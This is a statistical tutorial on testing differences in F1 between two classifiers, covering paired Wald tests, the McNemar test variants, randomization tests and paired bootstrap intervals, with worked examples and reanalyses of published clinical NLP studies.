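Requiring two models' separate intervals not to overlap is much stricter than using a paired test. Two 95% Wald intervals are separate only if the gap exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors. For A and B, the gap would have to exceed 0.26. With the same standard errors, it would have to exceed 0.19 to be significant in an unpaired test and 0.12 in the paired test.

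Readers who rely on whether the two models' intervals overlap can dismiss fairly strong evidence that one model is better. Suppose researchers test A and B on 2,000 notes with 100 positives, and every count in the joint table is four times as large. The F1 scores are still 0.80 and 0.72, but all standard errors are half as large. Model A's interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86 and model B's from 0.65 to 0.79, so they overlap. An unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.09, while the paired test gives 0.009, with an interval for the gap from 0.02 to 0.14.

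If two Wald intervals do not overlap, the paired difference is significant whatever the correlation, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. In their 2021 paper on single-model intervals, Takahashi and colleagues compared four sleep-staging programs by checking whether their intervals overlapped. The best program had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.805, with an interval from 0.801 to 0.809, and the runner-up's interval had an upper limit of 0.776. Using the overlap rule caused no error there, although the roughly 59,000 half-minute recordings were not independent because they came from only 62 people.

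*Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*, a study of eye images, instead uses an interval for the paired difference in macro F1. It treats the difference as supported only if the interval excludes zero.

An interval that includes zero does not show that two models are equal either. Supporting that claim requires a margin, chosen in advance, below which a difference would not matter. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes a non-inferiority test, which asks whether one model is worse than another by more than such a margin. The test adds the margin to the gap, then divides by the same paired standard error. With a margin of 0.05, the statistic for A against B is (0.08 + 0.05) / 0.061, or about 2.1, and the one-sided p-value is 0.017. The 500 notes therefore support the claim that A is at most 0.05 worse than B, even though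 they do not show that A is better. A hospital that wanted to replace A with a cheaper model B could not make the same claim for B, because the one-sided 95% limit allows B to be worse by as much as 0.18.

*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares a 3-billion-parameter language model with a 7-billion-parameter one on two datasets. The paired intervals for the F1 gap run from −0.010 to 0.050 and from −0.003 to 0.047. Because both include zero, the paper says the smaller model "matches or exceeds" the larger. The lack of significance is a poor reason for that wording, since a tiny test set would also have produced it. The lower ends of the intervals are better support, because they make it unlikely that the smaller model's F1 is more than 0.01 below the larger model's.

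### When a paper publishes only totals

The paired test needs the joint table, but most papers report only each model's precision, recall and F1. A reader who knows the number of positives can usually recover each model's separate counts from these figures. Model B's recall of 0.72 on 25 positives means 18 true positives, and its precision of 0.72 then means 25 flags, seven of them false positives. Rounding can leave more than one possible count.

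The missing information is how far the two models' answers overlap, and the totals limit that. A finds 20 of the 25 positives and B finds 18, so they must share between 13 and 18. They can share between zero and five false positives. That leaves 36 possible joint tables, and a reader can run the paired test on each:

| Assumed overlap | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible (13 positives, 0 false positives) | 0.100 | 0.43 |
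| Actual (17 positives, 3 false positives) | 0.061 | 0.19 |
| Largest possible (18 positives, 5 false positives) | 0.040 | 0.047 |

Only the last of the 36 tables gives a p-value below 0.05, so the totals alone are almost enough to show that the gap is not significant. In that last table the models differ on four notes, all in A's favour, and with so few discordant notes the normal approximation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.125, the chance that four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way.

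Itaya and colleagues applied this approach to a published comparison of programs that identify enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. The test set had 200 enhancers and 200 other sequences. The new program had an MCC of 0.514, against 0.480 for one of its predecessors. Itaya and colleagues worked out the separate counts from the published sensitivity and specificity, then varied the two unknown overlaps across their possible ranges. Every 95% interval for the difference included zero. The comparisons with the other earlier programs were also non-significant for almost every possible overlap.

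This works well when every possible table leads to the same conclusion. Often the possible p-values will fall on both sides of 0.05, and only the authors can determine which side is correct. For one comparison on one yes/no label, they could publish the eight counts of the joint table, which take up two lines.

A file of per-item predictions is more useful than pairwise joint tables, because later researchers can use it to compare a new model with all the old ones on the same notes. The file needs only an arbitrary item number, the reference label and each model's answer, so hospitals would not have to release any note text. It is also much more compact when a study covers many models. For the 46 models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, covering every pair would take 1,035 joint tables per condition, while one file with 380 rows would hold the same information.

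## McNemar's test and why it does not test F1

Many medical papers compare two models with a simple paired test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It works for any yes/no outcome recorded twice on the same people or items. When the outcome is whether a model labelled a note correctly, the test shows whether one model makes significantly fewer mistakes than the other. Papers often report its p-value for a difference in F1, which the test does not assess.

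### Counting discordant notes

Models A and B have ten discordant notes, on which exactly one of them is right. A is right on seven and B on three. If both models were equally accurate across the population of notes, each discordant note would be equally likely to favour A or B. The chance of A being right on seven or more would then be the chance of seven or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, which is 176 / 1,024. Doubling this to allow for an equally large lead for B gives a p-value of 0.34.

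This calculation does not use the 490 notes on which both models are right or both are wrong, so adding 4,500 easy negatives would leave the p-value at 0.34.

The same gap in accuracy can also give different p-values. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example in which two models score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 items, a difference of ten items. If only the better model is right on 11 items and only the other is right on 1, the p-value is 0.006. If those counts are 25 and 15, it is 0.15.

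### Four versions of the test

The coin calculation above is the exact version. McNemar's original version replaces it with a normal curve. If one model alone is right on b items and the other alone on c, the statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The square of z approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so many papers call this the chi-squared version. For A and B, z is 4 / √10, or 1.26, and the p-value is 0.21. The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before dividing, which raises the p-value to 0.34, close to the exact p-value.

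The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. A split of exactly 7 to 3 in A's favour has a probability of 120 / 1,024, or 0.117, so the mid-p value is 0.344 − 0.117, or 0.23.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test rejects a true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They also reanalysed a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, in which seven developed over-reactive airways and one recovered from them.

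| Version | p for A and B (7 to 3) | p for the children (7 to 1) | Mean rate of false rejections | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.21 | 0.034 | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.34 | 0.077 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Exact | 0.34 | 0.070 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 0.23 | 0.039 | 3.5% | 4.95% |

The exact version makes few false rejections, but it also misses real differences, because its p-values move in large jumps. With ten discordant items, a split of 9 to 1 gives a p-value of 0.021 and a split of 8 to 2 gives 0.109, with nothing in between, so a cut-off of 0.05 works like a cut-off of 0.021. In one set of scenarios, the exact version needed 49 pairs on average to reach 80% power, compared with 43 for mid-p.

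These scenarios had far fewer items than a typical set of clinical notes, but the number of discordant items matters more than the total. If two equally accurate models disagree on an average of ten out of 500 notes, the exact version rejects the null hypothesis in about 2.2% of test sets, the mid-p version in 4.1% and the chi-squared version in 4.3%.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, or the chi-squared version for anyone who can accept small but frequent breaches of the 5% limit. They advise against ever using the exact or continuity-corrected versions, yet a common rule uses both. For example, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies the exact version below 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected version at 25 or more. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses the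 exact version throughout.

The newer advice has had some effect. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to mid-p when there are fewer than 20 discordant items, citing Fagerland and colleagues. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, says that researchers often prefer mid-p for small to moderate samples.

Mid-p is the best default for small counts. The exact version is defensible where a guarantee matters, because its false rejection rate cannot exceed 5%. There is little reason to use the continuity correction now that any computer can do the exact calculation. Researchers should choose a version before they see the split, because the children's result is significant in only two of the four versions.

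### The six-item floor

Suppose two models disagree on five notes and the same model is right on all five. The exact p-value is 2 / 32, or 0.0625. No other split of five disagreements gives a smaller p-value, so the exact test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. Six disagreements that all favour one model give 2 / 64, or 0.031. The exact and continuity-corrected versions of the test need at least six disagreements to reach significance, the mid-p version needs five, and the uncorrected chi-squared version needs four.

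Discordant notes rarely all favour the same model, so studies usually need more than six of them. With ten, a significant result requires a split of at least 9 to 1 under all four versions of the test. Two good models may disagree on only a handful of notes, so researchers should check the number of discordant notes before they interpret a non-significant result.

*RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) does not test comparisons with fewer than five discordant questions. With the exact test that it uses, the limit should have been six. In one of its German-language comparisons, GPT-4o mini was 14.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the p-value was 0.39. Those figures correspond to 28 questions, of which 12 were discordant and split 8 to 4.

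A study of aphasia came close to the floor. Gutstein, Iorga and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying neuropathologic disease in primary progressive aphasia using narrative speech*, asked people to retell the story of Cinderella and used the transcripts to identify the disease behind their gradual loss of language. One classifier used numerical representations of the text from the language model BERT, and the other used classical measures such as word counts and grammatical relations. The test covered 69 people:

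| Group | People | F1 with BERT | F1 with classical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 37 | 93% | 87% |
| Another brain disease (a tauopathy) | 17 | 88% | 81% |
| Healthy | 15 | 91% | 81% |

BERT did better in every group, by six to ten points, but exact McNemar-type tests found no significant difference in any group or overall. The rounded F1 scores fit only one pair of totals, with 6 people misclassified using BERT and 11 using the classical measures. A difference of five people is too small to be significant here, because even if five people were misclassified only with the classical measures and none only with BERT, the two-sided p-value would be 0.0625.

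Gutstein and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only splits in BERT's favour and so halve the p-value. A 5 to 0 split would have been significant overall, at 0.031, so the classical measures were presumably right about at least one person BERT got wrong. Gutstein and colleagues sensibly conclude that the evidence was insufficient to call BERT better, but they do not claim that the two approaches perform equally well.

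### The test compares accuracy, not F1

The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is that both models make equally many errors in the population, which is the same as equal accuracy. F1 uses the number of errors too, but it also depends on how many positives the model finds. If E is the number of errors, FP + FN, the F1 formula becomes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E) = 2 / (2 + E / TP).

F1 therefore ranks models by their errors per true positive, while accuracy ranks them by total errors. The two rankings agree when the models have the same number of true positives, but they can disagree when one model flags many more notes than the other.

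Take two more models, C and D, on a test set with 25 positives:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 22 | 15 |
| False negatives | 3 | 10 |
| False positives | 12 | 2 |
| Errors | 15 | 12 |
| Errors per true positive | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| F1 score | 0.746 | 0.714 |

C has the higher F1 and D the higher accuracy. Suppose that C also finds all of D's 15 true positives and raises both of D's false alarms. Then only C is right on seven notes and only D is right on ten, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.63. On a test set ten times as large with the same proportions, the split would be 70 to 100 in D's favour, with a mid-p value of 0.02. Reporting that p-value beside the F1 scores would make it look like evidence that C is better. The paired F1 test from the previous section gives 0.22 on the larger set.

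This reversal also happens with real models. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could spot medical hazards in 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians had identified hazards in 165 of the messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 3 of them and raised 10 false alarms, so it made 172 errors and had an F1 of 0.034. GPT-5.5 found 53 and raised 252 false alarms, so it made 364 errors and had an F1 of 0.226.

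McNemar's test on all 2,000 messages would favour Gemini, with a p-value below one in a trillion no matter how much the two models' errors overlapped. But a program that never flagged anything would make fewer errors than either model, because its only errors would be the 165 hazards it missed. Basu and colleagues avoided this problem by running the test only on those 165 hazards.

For A and B, the choice of test makes little difference. A makes fewer errors and finds more positives, so it leads on both accuracy and F1, and the paired F1 test's p-value of 0.19 is close to the 0.21 from the chi-squared version of McNemar's test. If a paper reports only F1 scores and a McNemar p-value, readers cannot check whether the same is true of its models.

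*Appendix* (Dror and Reichart, 2018), a table of recommended tests for language-processing research, lists McNemar's test for counts of outcomes, but only resampling methods (bootstrap or permutation tests) for F1 and precision. Its entry for McNemar's test could mislead, because it describes the table used in the test as a single model's true and false positives and negatives. Comparing two models requires a table of one model's right and wrong answers against the other's. Running the test on model A's own confusion matrix would compare its five false positives with its five false negatives, giving a p-value of 1 regardless of how model B performed.

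### Separate tests on positives and negatives

One remedy is to run McNemar's test separately on the positives and the negatives. On the positives, a model is right when it finds the case, so the test compares recall. On the negatives, the test compares specificity, the share of negatives that a model leaves unflagged.

For A and B, the split is 3 to 1 on the positives, with an exact p-value of 0.63, and 4 to 2 on the negatives, with a p-value of 0.69. Both p-values are well above the combined test's 0.34 because the ten discordant notes are divided between two tests, leaving few for each. The test on the positives could not have been significant, since even a 4 to 0 split gives 0.125. For significance to be possible, the models would have to disagree on at least six of the 25 positives, or about a quarter.

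Running two tests also creates two chances of a false rejection. The usual correction is to halve the cut-off to 0.025 for each test, which raises the minimum number of discordant notes needed to reject from six to seven.

Testing positives and negatives separately can also reveal differences that the combined test hides. With the overlap assumed above, all seven discordant positives favour C (p = 0.016), and all ten discordant negatives favour D (p = 0.002). These differences almost cancel in the combined test, giving p = 0.63. A hospital would learn more from the separate results, which show that C misses fewer patients and D raises fewer false alarms.

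Neither test compares precision or F1, and a test on the positives alone can favour a model that flags nearly everything. In the Medicaid study, a simple word-based classifier found 160 of the 165 hazards but also flagged 1,665 of the 1,835 harmless messages. It had the highest recall of the 13 systems but an F1 of only 0.161. Basu and colleagues report specificity and F1 alongside recall, so readers can see when high recall comes with many false positives.

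### McNemar's test in medical papers

Many papers that report F1 use McNemar's test on all items together. *HealthContradict*, which tests how language models handle conflicting biomedical information, reports accuracy and macro-averaged F1, then applies the continuity-corrected McNemar's test to the correctness of each answer. The resulting p-value is valid for the difference in accuracy but not in macro-averaged F1.

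In *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025) use McNemar's test for two kinds of F1, and the justification differs between the two. They trained a model to interpret retinal scans for eye disease and compared it with ChatGPT-4o. In one task, the models assigned each of 276 scans to one of six stages and were scored by micro-averaged F1. This score equals accuracy as long as every scan gets exactly one stage, so McNemar's test is a reasonable choice for this task.

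The other task was to pick out the patients who needed urgent referral, 29 of 95. The new model's F1 on these patients was 0.67, against 0.50 for ChatGPT-4o, and Holland and colleagues again tested the difference with McNemar's test. The new model missed 6 of the 29 and wrongly flagged 17 other patients, making 23 errors in total. With 29 positives, an F1 of 0.50 could come from as few as 20 errors or as many as 58. The F1 scores alone therefore do not show which model made fewer errors on urgent referral, or whether the difference in errors was significant.

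de Jesus and colleagues, who compared five language models on Portuguese medical notes, measured F1, recall and balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. In the cardiology notes, Qwen-32B had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.89 and GPT-4o mini 0.86, which the paper calls similar. McNemar's test nevertheless gave a p-value below 0.05. The paper takes this to mean that the models made mistakes on different patients even though their overall accuracy was equivalent.

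McNemar's test cannot show that two models make mistakes on different patients. If each model makes 50 mistakes and they have none in common, the disagreements split 50 to 50 and the p-value is 1. A significant result means that one model made more mistakes than the other. When two models have similar balanced accuracy but McNemar's test gives a significant result, the reason is probably that the test compares total errors, while balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. On 500 notes with 25 positives, a model with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96 makes 24 errors, and a model with 0.88 for both makes 60. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.88, but McNemar's test would give a highly significant difference.

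The paper also suggests that random inconsistency in the models' answers may have contributed to the significant results. Inconsistency that leaves accuracy unchanged should make a significant result less likely, because it adds discordant patients to both sides about equally. For example, a split of 12 to 2 gives an exact p-value of 0.013, but adding ten patients to each side makes the split 22 to 12 and raises the p-value to 0.12.

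A study of newborns shows how fragile a result with a p-value just below 0.05 can be. In *Optimized ensemble learning framework for neonatal asphyxia prediction using perinatal clinical features*, Afzal, Amjad and colleagues (2026) predicted which babies would suffer asphyxia, a lack of oxygen around birth. Their models used a table of ten risk factors, such as the mother's age and prolonged labour, and were not language models. Afzal and colleagues compared two ways of adding artificial positive cases to the training data, a standard method called SMOTE and their own variant of it.

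The test set had 4,104 births, 1,740 of them positive. The two versions disagreed on 67 births, with the new one right on 42 and the standard one on 25. The F1 scores were 0.9452 and 0.9407, and the exact p-value was 0.0498. If the standard version had been right on one of those 42 births instead, the p-value would have been 0.086. For the actual split, the continuity-corrected test gives 0.051 and the mid-p test gives 0.038.

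The new method raised 18 fewer false alarms but missed one more case of asphyxia, a net lead of 17 births, so the significant result is no evidence that it finds more affected babies. Afzal and colleagues also compared the methods 15 times on different splits of the training data. The mean difference in F1 was 0.0003, with a 95% interval from −0.0015 to 0.0020. The gap of 0.0045 on the test set is more than twice the upper end of that interval, which suggests that much of the gap is due to luck.

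Afzal and colleagues call the result borderline and the advantage modest, but they still conclude that the new method is the best overall. An earlier table in their paper lists the standard method's accuracy as 95.1% instead of 94.9%, which would reduce the new method's lead from 17 births to about ten.

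## Randomization tests for a difference in F1

The exact version of McNemar's test calculates its p-value as if each discordant note were equally likely to favour either model. A randomization test uses the same 50% chance to decide whether to swap the two models' predictions on each discordant note, and it recalculates both F1 scores after each round of swaps, so its p-value applies to the difference in F1. It is also called a permutation test or, when it uses a random sample of the possible swaps, approximate randomization.

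R. A. Fisher introduced the idea of a randomization test in 1935, using the example of a colleague who claimed to taste whether milk or tea had gone into the cup first. As Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh recount in *Randomization Inference* (2024), Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to split eight cups into two groups of four, so someone guessing would have a 1/70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

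With two language models, the thing to shuffle is which model gave which answer:

1. Calculate the gap between the two F1 scores.
2. Toss a coin for each note. If it lands heads, swap the two models' answers on that note.
3. Recalculate both F1 scores and the gap between them.
4. Repeat for every possible set of swaps, or for a large random sample of them. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a gap at least as large as the original, in either direction.

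Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, explain the null hypothesis by imagining that a single system produced both sets of answers. The labels A and B are then arbitrary, and every way of attaching them to the answers is equally likely.

### Counting the arrangements for models A and B

Swapping has no effect on the 490 notes where A and B gave the same answer. The answers on each of the other ten can be swapped or left as they are, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements. Four of the ten are positives that only one model found, and six are negatives that only one model flagged. The F1 scores depend only on how many of these four true positives and six false positives are assigned to A.

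The table shows how many arrangements put A ahead by at least 0.08 in F1. In the original data, A has three of the finds and two of the false alarms.

| Finds given to A (of 4) | Ways to choose them | False alarms A can have (of 6) | Ways to choose them | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 to 2 | 22 | 88 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 or 1 | 5 | none is low enough | 0 | 0 |
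| Total | | | | 136 |

Swapping the two names in each of these arrangements reverses the difference in F1, so B is ahead by at least as much in another 136. The p-value is 272 / 1,024, or 0.27.

This is higher than the 0.19 from the paired large-sample test, mainly because 120 of the 272 arrangements are ties, with a gap of exactly 0.08. Counting half of the ties, as the mid-p version of McNemar's test does, gives 0.21. Leaving them all out would give 0.15, which is too low. Rounding error can make a program miss ties, so the program must allow for it when checking whether two gaps are equal.

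The same 1,024 arrangements can also be used to test the difference in accuracy. A made four fewer errors than B, and 352 arrangements have a difference of at least four, which gives the exact McNemar p-value of 0.34. The choice of score can matter far more than it does here. Smucker and colleagues compared two search systems on 50 queries, with mean average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 0.258 and 0.206. Shuffling gave a p-value of 0.014, while the sign test, which only counts the queries on which each system did better, gave 0.32. Smucker and colleagues advise testing the statistic that a paper reports.

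The Python library that Chandrahas (2026) presents in *evalci* tests the mean of per-item scores, so if each score records whether an answer was right, its permutation test compares accuracy rather than F1. Because F1 is not a mean of per-item scores, testing it requires a program that recalculates the whole score after each set of swaps, as *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) recommends for complex metrics.

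The six-item floor from McNemar's test also applies, because at least two arrangements, the original and its mirror image, always reach the observed gap.

### Sampling when there are too many arrangements

Each additional disagreement doubles the number of arrangements. Yeh tried every arrangement (at most 1,048,576) when two systems differed on up to 20 answers, and drew 1,048,576 arrangements at random when they differed on more.

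One of Yeh's examples compares the precision of two methods for finding grammatical modifiers in text:

| | Found by both | Only method 1 | Only method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct relations | 19 | 28 | 6 |
| Spurious relations | 5 | 43 | 9 |

Method 1 got 47 of its 95 answers right (49% precision), and method 2 got 25 of 39 right (64%). A chi-squared test, which treats the two methods' answers as independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while the randomization test gave one below 0.04. The methods differed on 86 answers, so an exact randomization test would have had to cover 2^86, or about 8 × 10^25, arrangements.

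A random sample of shuffles gives only an estimate of the p-value, but using more shuffles reduces the error. According to Smucker and colleagues, 100,000 shuffles estimate a p-value of 0.05 to within about 0.001. For A and B, 10,000 shuffles would estimate the p-value of 0.266 with a standard error of 0.004.

The obvious estimate is the number of shuffles that reach the observed gap, b, divided by the number of shuffles, m. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes false rejections too common. If ties are rare, a test at the 0.05 level with 100 shuffles rejects a true null hypothesis 6 times in 101, or 5.9% of the time. With 20 shuffles the rate is 9.5%. The correct formula is

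p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The added 1 counts the original data, which are one of the possible arrangements and always reach the observed gap. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that the formula is simply the share of arrangements that reach the gap once the original is included in the sample. The resulting p-value is slightly too high when the same arrangement can be drawn twice, but Phipson and Smyth put the excess at only about 2% of a p-value of 0.05 when there are 1,000 possible results.

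The correction hardly matters for a single test with 10,000 shuffles, but it matters more when a study compares many models. Testing every pair of 46 models takes 1,035 tests. With 1,000 shuffles each, about one p-value would be exactly zero even if all the models were interchangeable, and a zero stays significant under any adjustment for multiple tests. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares classifiers on 900 Reddit comments, avoids zeros by raising them to 1 / 10,000. That is almost the right value when no shuffle reaches the observed gap. But when one shuffle does, the p-value is still 1 / 10,000, about half what it should be.

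### Exact p-values without listing every arrangement

Sampling is often unnecessary even with many disagreements. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) presents an exact method for scores that are sums over items, such as the number of correct answers. Each item adds one of two amounts to the difference between the models, depending on whether the models' answers to it are swapped. The algorithm calculates the probabilities of the possible totals by adding one item at a time, a process called convolution.

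In the accuracy comparison of A and B, the first discordant note puts A one ahead or one behind, each with probability 1/2. After two notes, A is two ahead (probability 1/4), level (1/2) or two behind (1/4). After ten notes, the 1,024 arrangements give only 11 possible totals to keep track of. Adding the probabilities of all totals that put A at least four ahead or behind gives 0.34 again.

The fast Fourier transform speeds up the convolution when there are thousands of items. Zmigrod and colleagues timed their exact test on simulated results for programs that label words by part of speech. With 10,000 sentences, it took about a tenth of a second and was ten times as fast as drawing 20,000 random shuffles.

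F1 is a ratio computed from sums, so Zmigrod and colleagues extend the algorithm to it by jointly tracking four totals, the true positives and errors of each model. The computation then grows with at least the fourth power of the number of items, which is 62.5 billion for 500 items. They report timings only for accuracy.

For clinical notes, the calculation can be much smaller. We can leave out notes on which the models agree, and because a swap never changes the models' combined true positives or combined errors, two of the four totals determine the others. If each note has one yes/no label, it is enough to group the arrangements as in the table for A and B. With 100 discordant positives and 200 discordant negatives, there are 101 × 201 = 20,301 combinations to check, each weighted by the number of arrangements it represents. Yeh's example, with 34 correct and 52 spurious relations found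 by only one method, has 1,855 combinations. The full algorithm is more useful when each item contains several answers, such as when a model extracts a list of drugs from each note.

Grouping also speeds up random sampling. Takamura (2015), in *A Note on Approximate Randomization Test of F-measure*, draws the number of swaps for each type of disagreement instead of tossing a coin for every item. The inequality in the procedure's counting step is printed the wrong way round, so it counts the shuffles with a gap no larger than the observed one instead of those with a gap at least as large. Following the printed version would give a p-value of about 0.85 for A and B.

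### Equal F1 is not enough

Swapping the models' answers is justified only if they are exchangeable, meaning that each pair of answers is as likely to occur one way round as the other. For a yes/no label, model A must be as likely as model B to be the only one that finds a positive, and the same must hold for false alarms. The models then have equal recall and specificity, and therefore equal precision and F1. Exchangeability is a stronger assumption than equal F1, because a model with higher recall and lower precision can have the same F1 as the other.

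Consider two such models on a test set with 25 positives:

| | Model that flags often | Model that flags rarely |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 24 | 15 |
| False positives | 15 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| F1 score | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose the first model finds all 15 of the second model's positives. One model really has 39 flags and the other 15, but shuffling gives each about 27, which changes the spread of the F1 gaps. The delta method gives a standard error of 0.094 for the gap across real test sets and 0.091 for the shuffled gaps. On large test sets with these proportions, the randomization test would find a significant F1 gap about 5.7% of the time instead of 5%.

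The error grows when the scores are low and the models flag very different numbers of notes. Suppose one model finds 20 of 25 positives with 55 false alarms, and the other finds 7 of them with 3 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.40. If they share six of the positives and two of the false alarms, the rate of false rejections on large test sets is about 8.6%. The error should usually be small for two good models.

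Yeh's precision example also shows the effect. Method 1 gave more than twice as many answers as method 2 and had much higher recall, so the two were clearly not exchangeable. A paired delta-method test, which assumes only equal precision, gives a p-value of 0.055 on the same counts. Ignoring the pairing raises it to 0.11. Pairing therefore accounts for most of the difference between the chi-squared and randomization results, but the p-value falls below 0.05 only under the stronger assumption that the methods are exchangeable.

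Scores that are means over items, such as accuracy, are less sensitive to this problem. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the paired test for these scores has the right error rate in large samples even when only the means are equal. Permutation tests for two separate groups, however, can have a false rejection rate close to 100% in extreme cases where the groups differ greatly in size and spread. This is why *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) warns that a significant permutation test does not necessarily mean that the quantity of interest differs.

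The remedy in both works is to studentize the gap, which means dividing it by its standard error, recalculated for each arrangement, and comparing these ratios instead of the raw gaps. For F1, the ratio is the z statistic from the paired large-sample test. The studentized test is still exact if the models are exchangeable, and its error rate should approach 5% in large samples if only their F1 scores are equal. For A and B, the same 272 arrangements qualify, so the p-value stays at 0.27. Studentizing is probably worth the extra line of code when one model flags many more notes than the other.

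### How well the tests perform

Simulations of randomization tests often make the systems exchangeable. In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019), both simulated systems had exactly the same distribution of scores, and the permutation test had a false rejection rate of 5% with 50 queries, compared with 5.9% for a bootstrap test. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) also simulated data that met the permutation test's assumptions, because real systems nearly always differ at least a little. These results support the test when its assumptions hold, but they cannot show how it behaves when two models have equal F1 and unequal recall.

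Keller, Bengio and Wong (2005), in *Benchmarking Non-Parametric Statistical Tests*, used real documents, but the only F1 test they examined was a bootstrap test, which resamples items instead of swapping answers. They trained three classifiers to sort Reuters news stories into 101 categories and treated another 798,809 stories as the population, so they knew each classifier's true performance almost exactly. They then drew 500 test sets of each size, from 100 to 6,000 stories, and counted how often each significance test rejected a true null hypothesis.

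The bootstrap test for F1 made fewer false rejections than intended when it compared two support vector machines that differed in one mathematical component, even on fairly small test sets. It made too many on average when it compared a support vector machine with a neural network, especially on small sets. McNemar's test made fewer false rejections than intended but had little power, particularly when the classifiers were similar. McNemar's test compares error rates, so these results do not show that it would be a safer test of F1.

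Two versions of one language model, or one model with two prompts, probably resemble the similar classifiers. Two models from different companies may be closer to the dissimilar ones, and in that case a p-value just below 0.05 from a small test set deserves some suspicion. It is not known whether the randomization test would have done better on the Reuters data.

### Randomization tests in clinical studies

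Richter-Pechanski, Wiesenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning*, used Yeh's test for accuracy and F1. They trained language models to classify paragraphs of German cardiology letters into nine section types, such as patient history or medication. The test set had 9,675 paragraphs from 100 letters, including 281 of patient history and 1,627 of medication.

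One comparison was between a 110-million-parameter model and a 340-million-parameter version, each trained on 20 or 50 examples per section type. The larger model's F1 for patient history was on average 4.7 percentage points higher, but the difference was significant only with 50 examples. For medication, the differences of 0.1 to 0.4 points were not significant. Even with 281 positives, F1 is quite uncertain when a model makes many mistakes. With 20 examples, the smaller model had a precision of 44.6% and a recall of 62.2% on patient history, which implies a standard error of about 2.3 points for its F1 alone.

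Researchers must also choose what to swap. *A cascade of classifiers for extracting medication information from discharge summaries* swaps the two systems' outputs one whole summary at a time, which keeps all the drug entries from a document together. This is sensible because mistakes within one document may be related. The paper repeats the swapping 10,000 times and uses the add-one rule.

*Recognition of medication information from discharge summaries using ensembles of classifiers* describes a different procedure under the same name. It pools the entries from both systems and redistributes them at random, which destroys the pairing because an entry that both systems found can end up twice in the same set. For A and B, pooling all 50 flags and randomly assigning 25 to each model would give a p-value of 0.74 instead of 0.27.

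A permutation test of F1 may compare a model with chance rather than with another model. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, uses permutation tests to compare each model's F1 with random guessing. Two models can both be far better than chance without any evidence that one is better than the other.

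## Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals for the gap

A randomization test gives a p-value for the gap between two F1 scores, but not a range for the true gap. The paired large-sample test gives a range of −0.04 to 0.20 for models A and B, but it relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful with 25 positives. There are two ways to get a range by simulation instead. The paired bootstrap draws new test sets from the notes already labelled, while a Bayesian analysis draws populations that could plausibly have produced those notes.

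### The paired bootstrap

Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, sets out the procedure for any score. For A and B it works like this:

1. Draw 500 notes at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some notes will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep both models' answers attached to every note drawn.
3. Calculate both F1 scores on the new set and subtract one from the other.
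4. Repeat thousands of times, sort the gaps, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

A scores higher in about 90% of these resamples, B scores higher in about 9%, and they tie in the rest. The middle 95% of the gaps run from about −0.04 to 0.21, which is almost the same interval as the large-sample method gives.

Keeping the answers together preserves the pairing. Resampling the notes separately for each model would bring back the much wider interval for two independent test sets, −0.11 to 0.27. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, avoids this by scoring every method on the same 10,000 resamples of its 1,200 test reports. (If patients contribute several notes each, whole patients should be drawn instead of single notes.)

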